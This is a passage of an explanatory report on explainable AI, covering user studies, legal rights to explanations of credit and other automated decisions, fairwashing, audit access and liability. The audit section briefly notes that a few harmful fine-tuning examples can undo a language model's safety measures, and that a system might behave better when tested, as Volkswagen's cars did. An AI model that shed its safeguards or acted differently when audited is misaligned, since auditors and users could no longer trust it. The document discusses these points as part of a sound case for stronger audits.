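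The largest recent gain came from explanations that researchers had tuned to real people's decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people trying to tell AI-written text from human writing scored 50.2% with no explanation, 51.2% to 55.2% with five other kinds of explanation, and 63.8% with the tuned ones. A language model standing in for the participants scored 76.4% with explanations that left real people close to chance. A company that tests its explanations on a language model instead of on its staff could badly overestimate how much they help.

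It may be better for staff not to see the AI's advice before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared AI advice accompanied by explanations with a procedure that combines judgments made independently by people and AI. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the AI's advice, while the procedure raised accuracy by 3 points. The procedure did worse on fake hotel reviews, where people's own judgments were barely better than chance.

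Most of these experiments are short, and people may learn to use explanations better over time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reviewed 74 studies, only 10 of which included conditions in which participants learned whether they had been right. None tested the effect of that feedback by giving it to some people and not others. A loan officer who finds out a year later which of her decisions were mistakes might then make better use of the same explanations.

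### The objection from medicine

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reliably justify a prediction about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a better basis for trust. A heat map may show that a model used part of the lung without showing whether it responded to pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place, and doctors may assume it was the pneumonia. Doctors already use some drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

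Evidence on clinicians gives this objection some support. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong AI advice substantially lowered clinicians' performance, and they often couldn't tell it from correct advice. Explanations sometimes helped but occasionally made clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice.

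A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, is more favourable. Of the 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance. However, some of these results don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the AI's answers alone might account for most of that gain. Explanations also raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, which is a benefit only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

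The strongest reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations can reveal faults that validation on past records misses, such as the pneumonia model's asthma rule. A trial that used the model to decide admissions might also have exposed that rule, but only after patients with asthma had been sent home.

This is a good reason for developers to use explanations when they look for faults before release, but a much weaker reason for a doctor to rely on a heat map at the bedside, where validation should be given more weight.

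### What an explanation report should state

Anyone who offers an explanation as evidence should state at least which method produced it, what the method compared the person with, and how the explanations did in tests of fidelity, stability and use. The user test is easy to leave out. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, note that studies often rely on automated measures instead, though their own study of a model that estimates gestational age involved only ten sonographers. The first lender's report might look like this (with invented results):

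| What to state | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Method and version | Shapley values from 500 samples per applicant; version 2.1 of the explanation software, version 4 of the credit model |
| Reference population | The 10,000 applicants in the lender's trial, with inputs varied independently |
| Fidelity score | Analysts replaced each input of 500 refused applicants with a typical value for approved ones. Replacing the main reason lowered the estimate most in 88% of cases |
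| Stability across repeated runs | The main reason stayed the same in all 20 runs for 93% of applicants, and after retraining for 79% |
| Results with users | Loan officers caught 34% of the model's wrongful refusals with explanations and 41% without; they caught 62% of its wrongful approvals either way |

If the difference in the last row is too large to be due to chance, the lender should not show these explanations to its loan officers. Its analysts could still use them to look for faults in the model. If the lender also copied the main reason from each explanation into its refusal letters, about one letter in eight would name an input that mattered less than another, by the lender's own test.

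## What explanation can an affected person demand?

A refusal letter that names the wrong main reason may break the law, depending partly on where the applicant lives. American law gives refused credit applicants a right to the actual reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The main European right to an explanation covers many more kinds of decision, but applies mostly to those that a computer makes alone.

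### The European right of access

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

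Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data a company holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company normally has a month to reply and can't charge for it.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It mentions "an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71, part of its preamble, and recitals don't create rights by themselves. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter for people who apply EU data protection law, describes the debate before the courts resolved it, when most academics and data protection authorities already thought that Article 15 contained such a right.

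### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The question arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, after a lender turned down a woman because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

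If the CJEU had accepted this argument, she might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't have given her one because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU instead ruled that calculating the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case the German court had found that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

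The CJEU didn't set a percentage. The score clearly determines the outcome if a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, but the agency can argue that it doesn't if the bank's loan officers approve 40 of them. A lender that runs its own model might also argue that a loan officer makes the final decision, though European regulators don't accept a token review as human involvement. Applicants can't see how often loan officers override a model, so the counts of overrides that NIST suggests under MEASURE 2.8 could help settle whether an applicant has this right.

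The warehouse worker's case is simpler, because the second lender automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 35%.

### What the company has to explain

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. But when she asked Dun & Bradstreet about this, it sent her information that suggested her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

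An expert appointed by a court in Vienna listed the information the affected person needed, including the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

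The CJEU confirmed that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation", but didn't adopt the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are complicated. The judges added that a national court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

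The words "actually applied" effectively make fidelity a legal requirement. The CJEU wouldn't accept a letter that gives only what ISO/IEC call a justification, which is a reason that would have been sufficient whether or not it affected the decision. The first lender's letters that name the wrong main reason might not be acceptable either. Fresz and colleagues compared the requirements of several areas of European law and concluded that existing explanation methods don't fully meet them, especially on fidelity and on showing how certain an explanation is.

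The applicant still has little power to check the explanation herself. She can see whether the company has her date of birth right, but she can't run its model. If the company believes a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she can see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that a country can't decide the matter in advance.

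This compromise is sensible because it lets a company protect its weights from competitors without making it the only judge of whether its explanation is true. But the process can be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and in February 2025 the courts were still working out what the company had to tell the woman affected.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

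Article 86 gives affected people a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

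Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person plays a real part. If a loan officer considers the first lender's model alongside a bank statement and an interview, a refused applicant may have no right under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR but could use Article 86. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The required explanation may also be less detailed. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* says the deployer has to explain the role of the AI and the content of the decision, but not the logic behind it. On that reading, "our model advised refusal and our loan officer agreed" might almost be enough. However, a recital to the Act says the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and it's hard to contest a refusal without knowing the reasons. A court could therefore reasonably read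 "main elements" to include the main reasons.

It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the 2026 amendments postponed the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for Annex III systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so an applicant could argue that the delay doesn't affect it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, so a lender could reply that its model isn't legally high-risk yet. Until December 2027, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

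### Planned changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including a new structure for Article 22. By March 2026, the governments' first compromise text seemed to have dropped the new structure, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. (EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.)

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later draft of the governments' position from June, would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would help the second lender, whose staff could look up four numbers in a table. The draft would also let companies refuse abusive requests for access, such as one from a person who hopes to be refused so they can demand compensation. Neither change would stop the warehouse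 worker from asking why he was turned down.

These changes aren't law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, after which the two sides have to negotiate.

### Refused credit in the United States

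US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. But since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have given applicants who are refused credit a right to reasons. A lender that refuses a consumer must notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that they didn't meet its internal standards.

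The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender can't omit a principal reason even if it would baffle the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

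For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The commentary was written with simple scorecards in mind, but the same comparisons work with Shapley values. For the warehouse worker, the two comparisons give different reasons.

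In the second lender's model, the people who only just pass have a higher income and a late payment, which puts them at 33%. The worker also has a late payment, so his low income accounts for the whole 12-point gap between him and them. If he is instead compared with all applicants, only a tenth of whom have late payments, his late payment accounts for 8.1 points of the gap and his income for 6.9. One lender could therefore list "income" as the reason and another "late payment, income" for the same man and the same model, and both would have a good case that they had complied.

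If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Reading the report may help the applicant find an error more than a two-word reason would.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) warned in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse for vague reasons, or tick the nearest item on a sample form if it isn't the real reason. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of any circular before citing it. But both warnings follow from Regulation B and its commentary, which withdrawing a circular doesn't change.

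### State laws

Outside credit, Americans have fewer rights to be told the reasons for a decision. Someone affected by a federal agency's high-impact AI may be able to appeal under M-25-21 but can't demand to know what influenced the output. Some states give affected people more rights.

Under a Minnesota privacy law that took effect in July 2025, people can question the result of automated profiling that significantly affects them and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision and what they could do to get one in future, which is close to a legal right to a counterfactual. They can review the data and have the decision reconsidered if the data were wrong. However, the law exempts many financial institutions and much of the data they hold, so it would probably be more useful to a rejected rental applicant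 than to the warehouse worker.

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. It would have entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how the AI system contributed and what data it used, and to a chance to correct the data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 2027 and focuses on notice, correction and human review. Because Colorado has changed the law twice in under a year, companies should check the current statute before they draft their notices.

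### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since loosened the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies can now automate significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are still more tightly restricted.

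In exchange, a company that makes these decisions without meaningful human involvement must give people information about them and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. People also keep their right of access, but UK courts don't have to follow *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU. A loan applicant in the UK may therefore have a weaker claim than one in the EU to an explanation of what the lender's model actually did.

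### Three letters to the warehouse worker

Suppose the second lender treats any income below $30,000 a year as low and has recorded the worker's income as $27,000. It could base its letter on an attribution:

> We refused your application because our credit model put your risk of default at 45%. The average for our applicants is 30%. Your late payment added 8.1 points to your estimate, and your income of $27,000 added 6.9.

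It could send a counterfactual:

> We refused your application because our credit model put your risk of default at 45%. If your income had been at least $30,000 instead of $27,000, the estimate would have been 33% and we would have approved the loan.

Or it could describe its process:

> We use a credit model to estimate each applicant's risk of default from their income and payment history. We built the model from records of past loans and test it every year. Your estimated risk was above our limit.

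| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Process description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Probably enough, if he can follow the comparison with the average | Possibly enough, but he can't tell that the model used his late payment | Not enough, because it doesn't explain his own result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably enough | Probably enough | Covers the role of the AI but hardly the main elements of the decision |
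| Regulation B | Enough | Enough if income was the only principal reason | Not enough |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Probably enough | Probably enough | Doubtful, though the law doesn't specify how much detail he should get |
| Can he find an error? | Yes, in either input | Only in his income | No |
| Can he contest the decision? | Partly, since he doesn't know the limit | Yes, by disputing his income | Only by criticising the procedure |
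| Can he change the outcome? | He may try to change the wrong thing | Yes, if he can earn more | No |

Suppose the late payment belongs to another man with the same name. The worker could discover this error from the attribution but not from the counterfactual. However, correcting it would only lower the estimate to 37%, so the lender would still refuse him. Now suppose the late payment is his, but the lender used an old payslip and he now earns $31,000. He could discover this error from either letter, but only the counterfactual shows him that correcting it would get him the loan.

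He can't discover either mistake from the process description. A letter that describes the process is also the easiest for the lender to write, because the lender can send the same one to every refused applicant.

### The case for counterfactual notices

Wachter and colleagues wanted a counterfactual notice to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, without requiring the company to reveal its trade secrets. The worker can understand that he was $3,000 short without knowing what a Shapley value is.

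Counterfactuals are also relatively easy to check. An auditor with access to the model can enter $30,000 and see whether the estimate falls to 33%. To check the attribution, the auditor would also need to know which applicants the lender used for comparison and how it treated correlated inputs. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, companies in the EU also have some reason to think a court would accept a counterfactual as an explanation.

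Counterfactual explanations can be hard to act on. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that a change in an input may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that one action may change several inputs. If the first lender tells the freelance designer to earn $6,000 more, she might move to another city for better-paid work. Her time at her current address would then fall to zero, which could push her estimate back over 10%. Sometimes the applicant can only wait. Fresz and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that they would have received the loan if they had worked for at least five years.

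The advice can also go out of date. If the worker takes a year to raise his income to $30,000 and the lender has meanwhile lowered its limit from 35% to 30%, his new estimate of 33% will be too high. The lender's explanation of the first decision was true, but it didn't guarantee the outcome of the next one. The lender should say so in the letter, or commit to honouring the advice for a fixed period.

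Another objection is that the company chooses which counterfactual to send. The designer could have got under the limit by earning more or by paying off $4,000 of debt, and a lender that sells debt consolidation loans might prefer to mention the debt. A company could also leave out a change that would embarrass it and send one that sounds innocent. Sending several counterfactuals would reduce this problem, although a model with forty inputs could have thousands of them.

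A counterfactual also gives a person only limited grounds to contest a decision. The worker knows that $30,000 would have been enough, but he doesn't know whether it's reasonable to draw the line there. To argue about that, he'd need test results showing whether people who earn $27,000 default more often than people who earn $30,000.

These are good objections to sending a counterfactual alone, but most of them apply to attributions too, and a lender doesn't have to choose. It could write:

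> Our credit model estimated your risk of default at 45%, and we refuse applications above 35%. The model used only your income of $27,000 and a late payment in March last year. With an income of at least $30,000, the estimate would have been 33% and we would have approved the loan. Without the late payment, it would have been 37% and we would still have refused. If either fact is wrong, or if we should consider something else, you can ask a member of staff to review the decision. We may change our model or our limit before you apply again.

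This explanation takes less than a minute to read. The worker can check both facts, see which one matters more for this decision, and challenge the result. If there were more inputs, the lender would have to leave out some combinations, but it could still list the data it used and give two or three changes that people can realistically make.

### Why a letter can't reveal a pattern

Even this letter wouldn't help the worker find out whether the lender discriminates. Occasionally one explanation is enough, as with the counterfactuals that changed Black law students' race. But most lenders don't use race as an input, so changing it can't change their estimates.

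People in different groups can receive the same explanation, as with the freelance designer's letter. Suppose the first lender's model penalises a short time at the current address, and so wrongly refuses a larger share of good borrowers in group B because they move house more often. Refused applicants in both groups who had just moved would get a letter that names their address as a reason, and that letter could be entirely accurate.

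Collecting the letters wouldn't solve the problem either. In the lender's trial of 10,000 applicants, the model would have wrongly refused 360 of the 7,200 good borrowers in group A and 255 of the 1,700 in group B, a rate three times as high. Someone who gathered all 615 letters might still conclude that group A was treated worse. They couldn't work out the rates from the letters alone, because most good borrowers were approved and approved applicants don't get letters.

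So somebody outside the team that built the model needs the error rates for each group. None of the rights above clearly entitles an applicant to them, since these rights concern the person's own data or the decision about them. Publishing the rates would let applicants and journalists compare lenders, though a rate for a group of 20 borrowers would be too uncertain to mean much and might expose individuals. A regulator could receive the full figures in confidence, including the number of people in each group and how the lender found out who would have repaid. (What a regulator or court can do with them is a separate matter.)

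The lender may not have the figures. Regulation B generally stops US lenders from asking about race or ethnicity for ordinary consumer loans, so analysts often have to guess applicants' groups from their names and addresses. Mortgage lenders do have to collect this information, and the government publishes much of it. Analysts can use the published records to compare refusal rates between groups, but not error rates, because the records don't show which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

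## What can a regulator, auditor or court conclude from an explanation?

A regulator can obtain figures that applicants never see, but it usually gets them from the company it is investigating, along with the company's explanation of them. The company benefits if that explanation is reassuring. For example, the first lender's model might refuse people with heavy debts and also wrongly refuse 15% of good borrowers in group B, compared with 5% in group A. The lender would rather tell a regulator about the debts than about the wrongful refusals.

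### When interests conflict

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial uses of explanations. Engineers who use attributions to debug their own model are cooperating, since they all want to find the fault. A bank and a customer who suspects it of discrimination are adversaries, because the customer may use whatever the bank tells her to challenge its decision.

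The argument starts from the premise that people want explanations as a reason to trust a decision or a basis for contesting it, and that a false explanation is no good for either. A doctor who explains her decisions to the same patients for years has an incentive to tell the truth, because they will eventually notice if she doesn't, but a refused applicant gets only one letter and can't test whether its explanation is true.

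Bordt and colleagues then argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for an output. Each explanation method rests on assumptions that are reasonable but optional, so a company can choose the explanation it likes best without falsifying anything. It can vary the method, its settings, the reference population and even the model. The second lender could change the main reason it gives for refusing the warehouse worker from his late payment to his income by comparing him with a different population.

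Their experiments suggest that this freedom is considerable. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their attributions could differ even when their predictions matched. So a company could train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most presentable explanations.

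A counterfactual about the worker's income is either right or wrong, so the claim that there is no true reason goes a little too far. But the company chooses which true statements to make. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group but tells a refused applicant only that he needed double the income.

### Fairwashing

A company can also publish a flattering summary of its whole model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false perception that a model is fair. Publishing such a summary doesn't require changing the model, whereas Slack's team had to rebuild a model to fool explanation software.

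The researchers trained an opaque model to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The share it predicted would earn that much differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. Their software then searched for short lists of readable rules that imitated the model but treated men and women more equally. The best list agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. On reoffending data, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but the rules agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases.

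High fidelity gives little protection against this. Suppose the first lender publishes a list of rules that matches its model exactly, except that it approves 170 of the 255 good borrowers in group B whom the model would have refused in the trial. The list agrees with the model on 8,730 of the 8,900 good borrowers, or 98%, but it refuses 5% of good borrowers in both groups and so shows none of the difference between the model's refusal rates for the two groups.

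Producing a fair-looking explanation was even easier for single decisions. For every woman the model had rejected in the relevant part of the census data, the software found a set of rules that also rejected her but showed no gap among people similar to her.

### If the reviewer runs the analysis

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a reviewer should ignore the company's explanations. The reviewer has to be able to run the model even to check whether an explanation relates to it, and can then test the model's decisions directly.

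This is good advice about explanations that a company supplies, but it is less convincing about those the reviewer produces, because a reviewer may not know what to test without them. With the COVID-19 X-ray models, for example, the idea of swapping the markers came from the saliency maps. Bordt and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods. They care mainly that the examiner designs and runs the tests.

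A reviewer can remove most of the company's freedom by choosing the method, settings and reference population before seeing any results, and by running the analysis on cases the company didn't select. Aïvodji and colleagues found that their rules tended to match the model slightly less well on people outside the group they were built to persuade, so fresh cases may help expose fairwashing. The reviewer should also check who is affected when the explanation and the model disagree, which in the lender's case would be 170 people, all in group B.

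Comparison with outcomes matters most, so the reviewer also needs the repayment records from the lender's trial.

### Documents, queries and internals

How much a reviewer can check depends on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the main levels of access, which are applied here to the credit model.

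| Access | What the reviewer gets | What they can check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside-the-box | Documents, data, code and internal test results | Whether the provider tested the model on its training loans | Anything nobody recorded, or records that don't match the model |
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs they submit | Whether a trivial change in income alters the estimate | Rare failures that they didn't think to try |
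| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the values a network calculates on the way to its answer | Whether those values reveal an applicant's group | Faults in the parts they can't see |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights, and the ability to retrain it | Whether it contains a disguise for artificial records | Why the provider built it that way |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Documents alone could describe a model that the company no longer uses. A company could also give auditors a better-behaved model than its customers get, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The auditor therefore has to confirm which version is being tested.

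Casper and colleagues want more than this minimum. Queries show only a sample of what a system can do, and the results depend on which queries the auditor chose. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an auditor with black-box access can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer, which matters if someone could later remove the filter. An auditor with white-box access can test the parts separately, search much more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, and retrain the model to see whether harmful abilities return. Other researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures.

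Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. If she can only query the model, she can only collect conversations and look for bias. With internal access, she can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activations. If every classifier she tries fails, the model probably isn't adapting to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a few hundred unbiased conversations, although a better classifier might succeed later.

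Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or bringing them into secure rooms on the company's premises. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, as accountants do.

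Some of these researchers worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so they had a professional interest in better access. Their argument is still persuasive for large language models. It applies less to a credit model with five inputs, where a regulator could answer most questions using queries, training records and repayment data. White-box access also doesn't settle which explanation is correct, because it gives the reviewer more methods to choose from.

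### What European authorities can obtain

The AI Act gives authorities more access than it gives customers. Under Article 74, the national authorities that supervise the market can have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. Providers can give this access remotely. For the credit model, the authority would normally be the country's financial supervisor.

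Authorities can get the source code only by reasoned request. They must need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. This order suits most investigations, since a supervisor could learn more from the lender's 10,000 loans than from a month of reading code. But a neural network's code may be a few hundred lines that are useless without the trained weights. The Act expressly lets notified bodies request a model's parameters as a last resort, while Article 74 refers only to source code, so a provider might dispute an authority's right to the weights.

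Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documentation when they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough to establish whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the market authority to organise a test of the system. Someone who suspects discrimination can complain to one of these bodies, which may be able to get evidence that refusal letters don't contain. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities, so a supervisor could ask the lender for its repayment records.

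These powers will be of limited use against most Annex III systems until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. Companies also don't know what they will have to show. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight people who work on AI, law or compliance in Europe about explanations under the Act. The interviewees complained that Articles 13 and 14 contain no clear standard for an interpretable output. Several expected companies to do the minimum, and one predicted "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements". Some also said that many organisations lack staff who can use explanation tools properly.

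Of the 50 people Dhaini and colleagues contacted, eight agreed to take part, and seven of those worked in the private sector, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. Two participants also said that making a model more transparent makes it less accurate, but Rudin's evidence on simple models contradicts this for many tabular datasets. Their worry about box-ticking is more plausible, since a provider could try to meet a vague duty by attaching an attribution chart to every output.

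### An explanation in an assurance case

An assurance case prevents some of this by making the company say exactly which claim each piece of evidence supports. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Yan Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how an explanation can fit into an assurance case, using the example of a system that advises doctors when a patient can come off a mechanical ventilator. Engineers usually check safety-critical software against a specification, but nobody can write down the right answer for every patient in advance, and doctors can't read the rule the model learned.

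Jia and colleagues use feature importance as evidence for one part of the safety argument. A doctor can recognise that relying on an irrelevant feature of the patient's record would be dangerous. But a model could use all the right inputs and still recommend removing the ventilator too early, so Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety.

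A case for the first lender's model could look like this (again with invented results):

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the model is fit to advise loan officers on loans of up to a year | All four claims below | Not supported |
| 1. It seldom refuses people who would repay | It would have refused 6.9% of good borrowers in the trial, against a limit of 8% | Supported |
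| 2. Its wrongful refusals don't fall much more heavily on one group | The rates were 5% for group A and 15% for group B | Contradicted |
| 3. Its refusals depend mainly on applicants' finances | Attributions named debts, income or missed payments as the main reason for 460 of 500 refused applicants, and changing the inputs mostly confirmed this | Supported for this version |
| 4. Loan officers catch enough of its mistakes | They caught 41% of wrongful refusals without explanations and 34% with them | Doubtful |

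The attributions support only the third claim. Even perfect attributions couldn't establish the top claim, which requires all four. A reviewer who is 30% confident in the second claim therefore can't be more than 30% confident in the top one.

An explanation that revealed a fault would count for much more. If the attributions had identified the applicant's address as the main reason for most refusals, and tests had confirmed it, the third claim would fail and so would the top claim. The asthma rule counted against the pneumonia model in the same way. A reviewer can therefore reject a system because of an explanation more easily than approve one, and so should be suspicious if a company reports only reassuring explanations.

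The third claim also applies only to the version of the system that was analysed. Retraining can change the main reasons, so the analysts would have to repeat the work for each new version.

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes something similar for Britain's National Health Service, which already requires a safety case and a hazard log for its computer systems. Staff would record evidence from explanations in those documents. This seems better than a separate explainability report, because whoever approves the system would see an odd attribution next to the related hazard.

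### What a court can ask for

In court, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to prove what went wrong, while the company holds most of the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive tries to correct this. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

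Suppose a company sells hospitals a model like the pneumonia one. A hospital follows its advice and sends home a patient with asthma, who suffers permanent lung damage and sues the company. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than just hand over a file of model weights.

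The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows either that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Missing test records could therefore hurt a provider in court as well as with a regulator.

A further presumption applies in complicated cases. If the patient would face excessive difficulty, even after disclosure, in proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused her harm, she needs to show only that this is likely. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works to benefit from the presumption. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

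An explanation could help either side. A court-appointed expert could run the patient's record through the model with and without asthma. If only the estimate without asthma crosses the hospital's threshold for admission, the asthma input changed the model's advice. This is close to the causation question lawyers often ask, whether the harm would have happened but for the defect. The expert's result covers only the software, so the court would also need medical evidence about whether admission would have saved her lungs, and evidence from the hospital about whether the doctor would have overruled the advice anyway.

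In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (2024), the legal scholar Ljupcho Grozdanovski criticised the EU's proposed evidence rules for mainly helping courts decide whether a defendant followed standards such as those in the AI Act. In his view, a fair trial also requires explanations of how the system worked and why it produced the harmful output, because the parties can't argue about a cause they don't understand.

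A presumption partly meets his criticism, since it can let the patient win without knowing what happened inside the model. But the criticism becomes stronger once the company tries to rebut the presumption. If the company's expert produces an attribution in which asthma barely matters, the patient needs a way to challenge it. Asking the company for a second explanation probably won't help much if Bordt and colleagues are right, but letting her expert access the model might.

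The directive wouldn't help the warehouse worker, because a refused loan is a purely economic loss and the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on a company's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Claims based on fault now depend mostly on national law.

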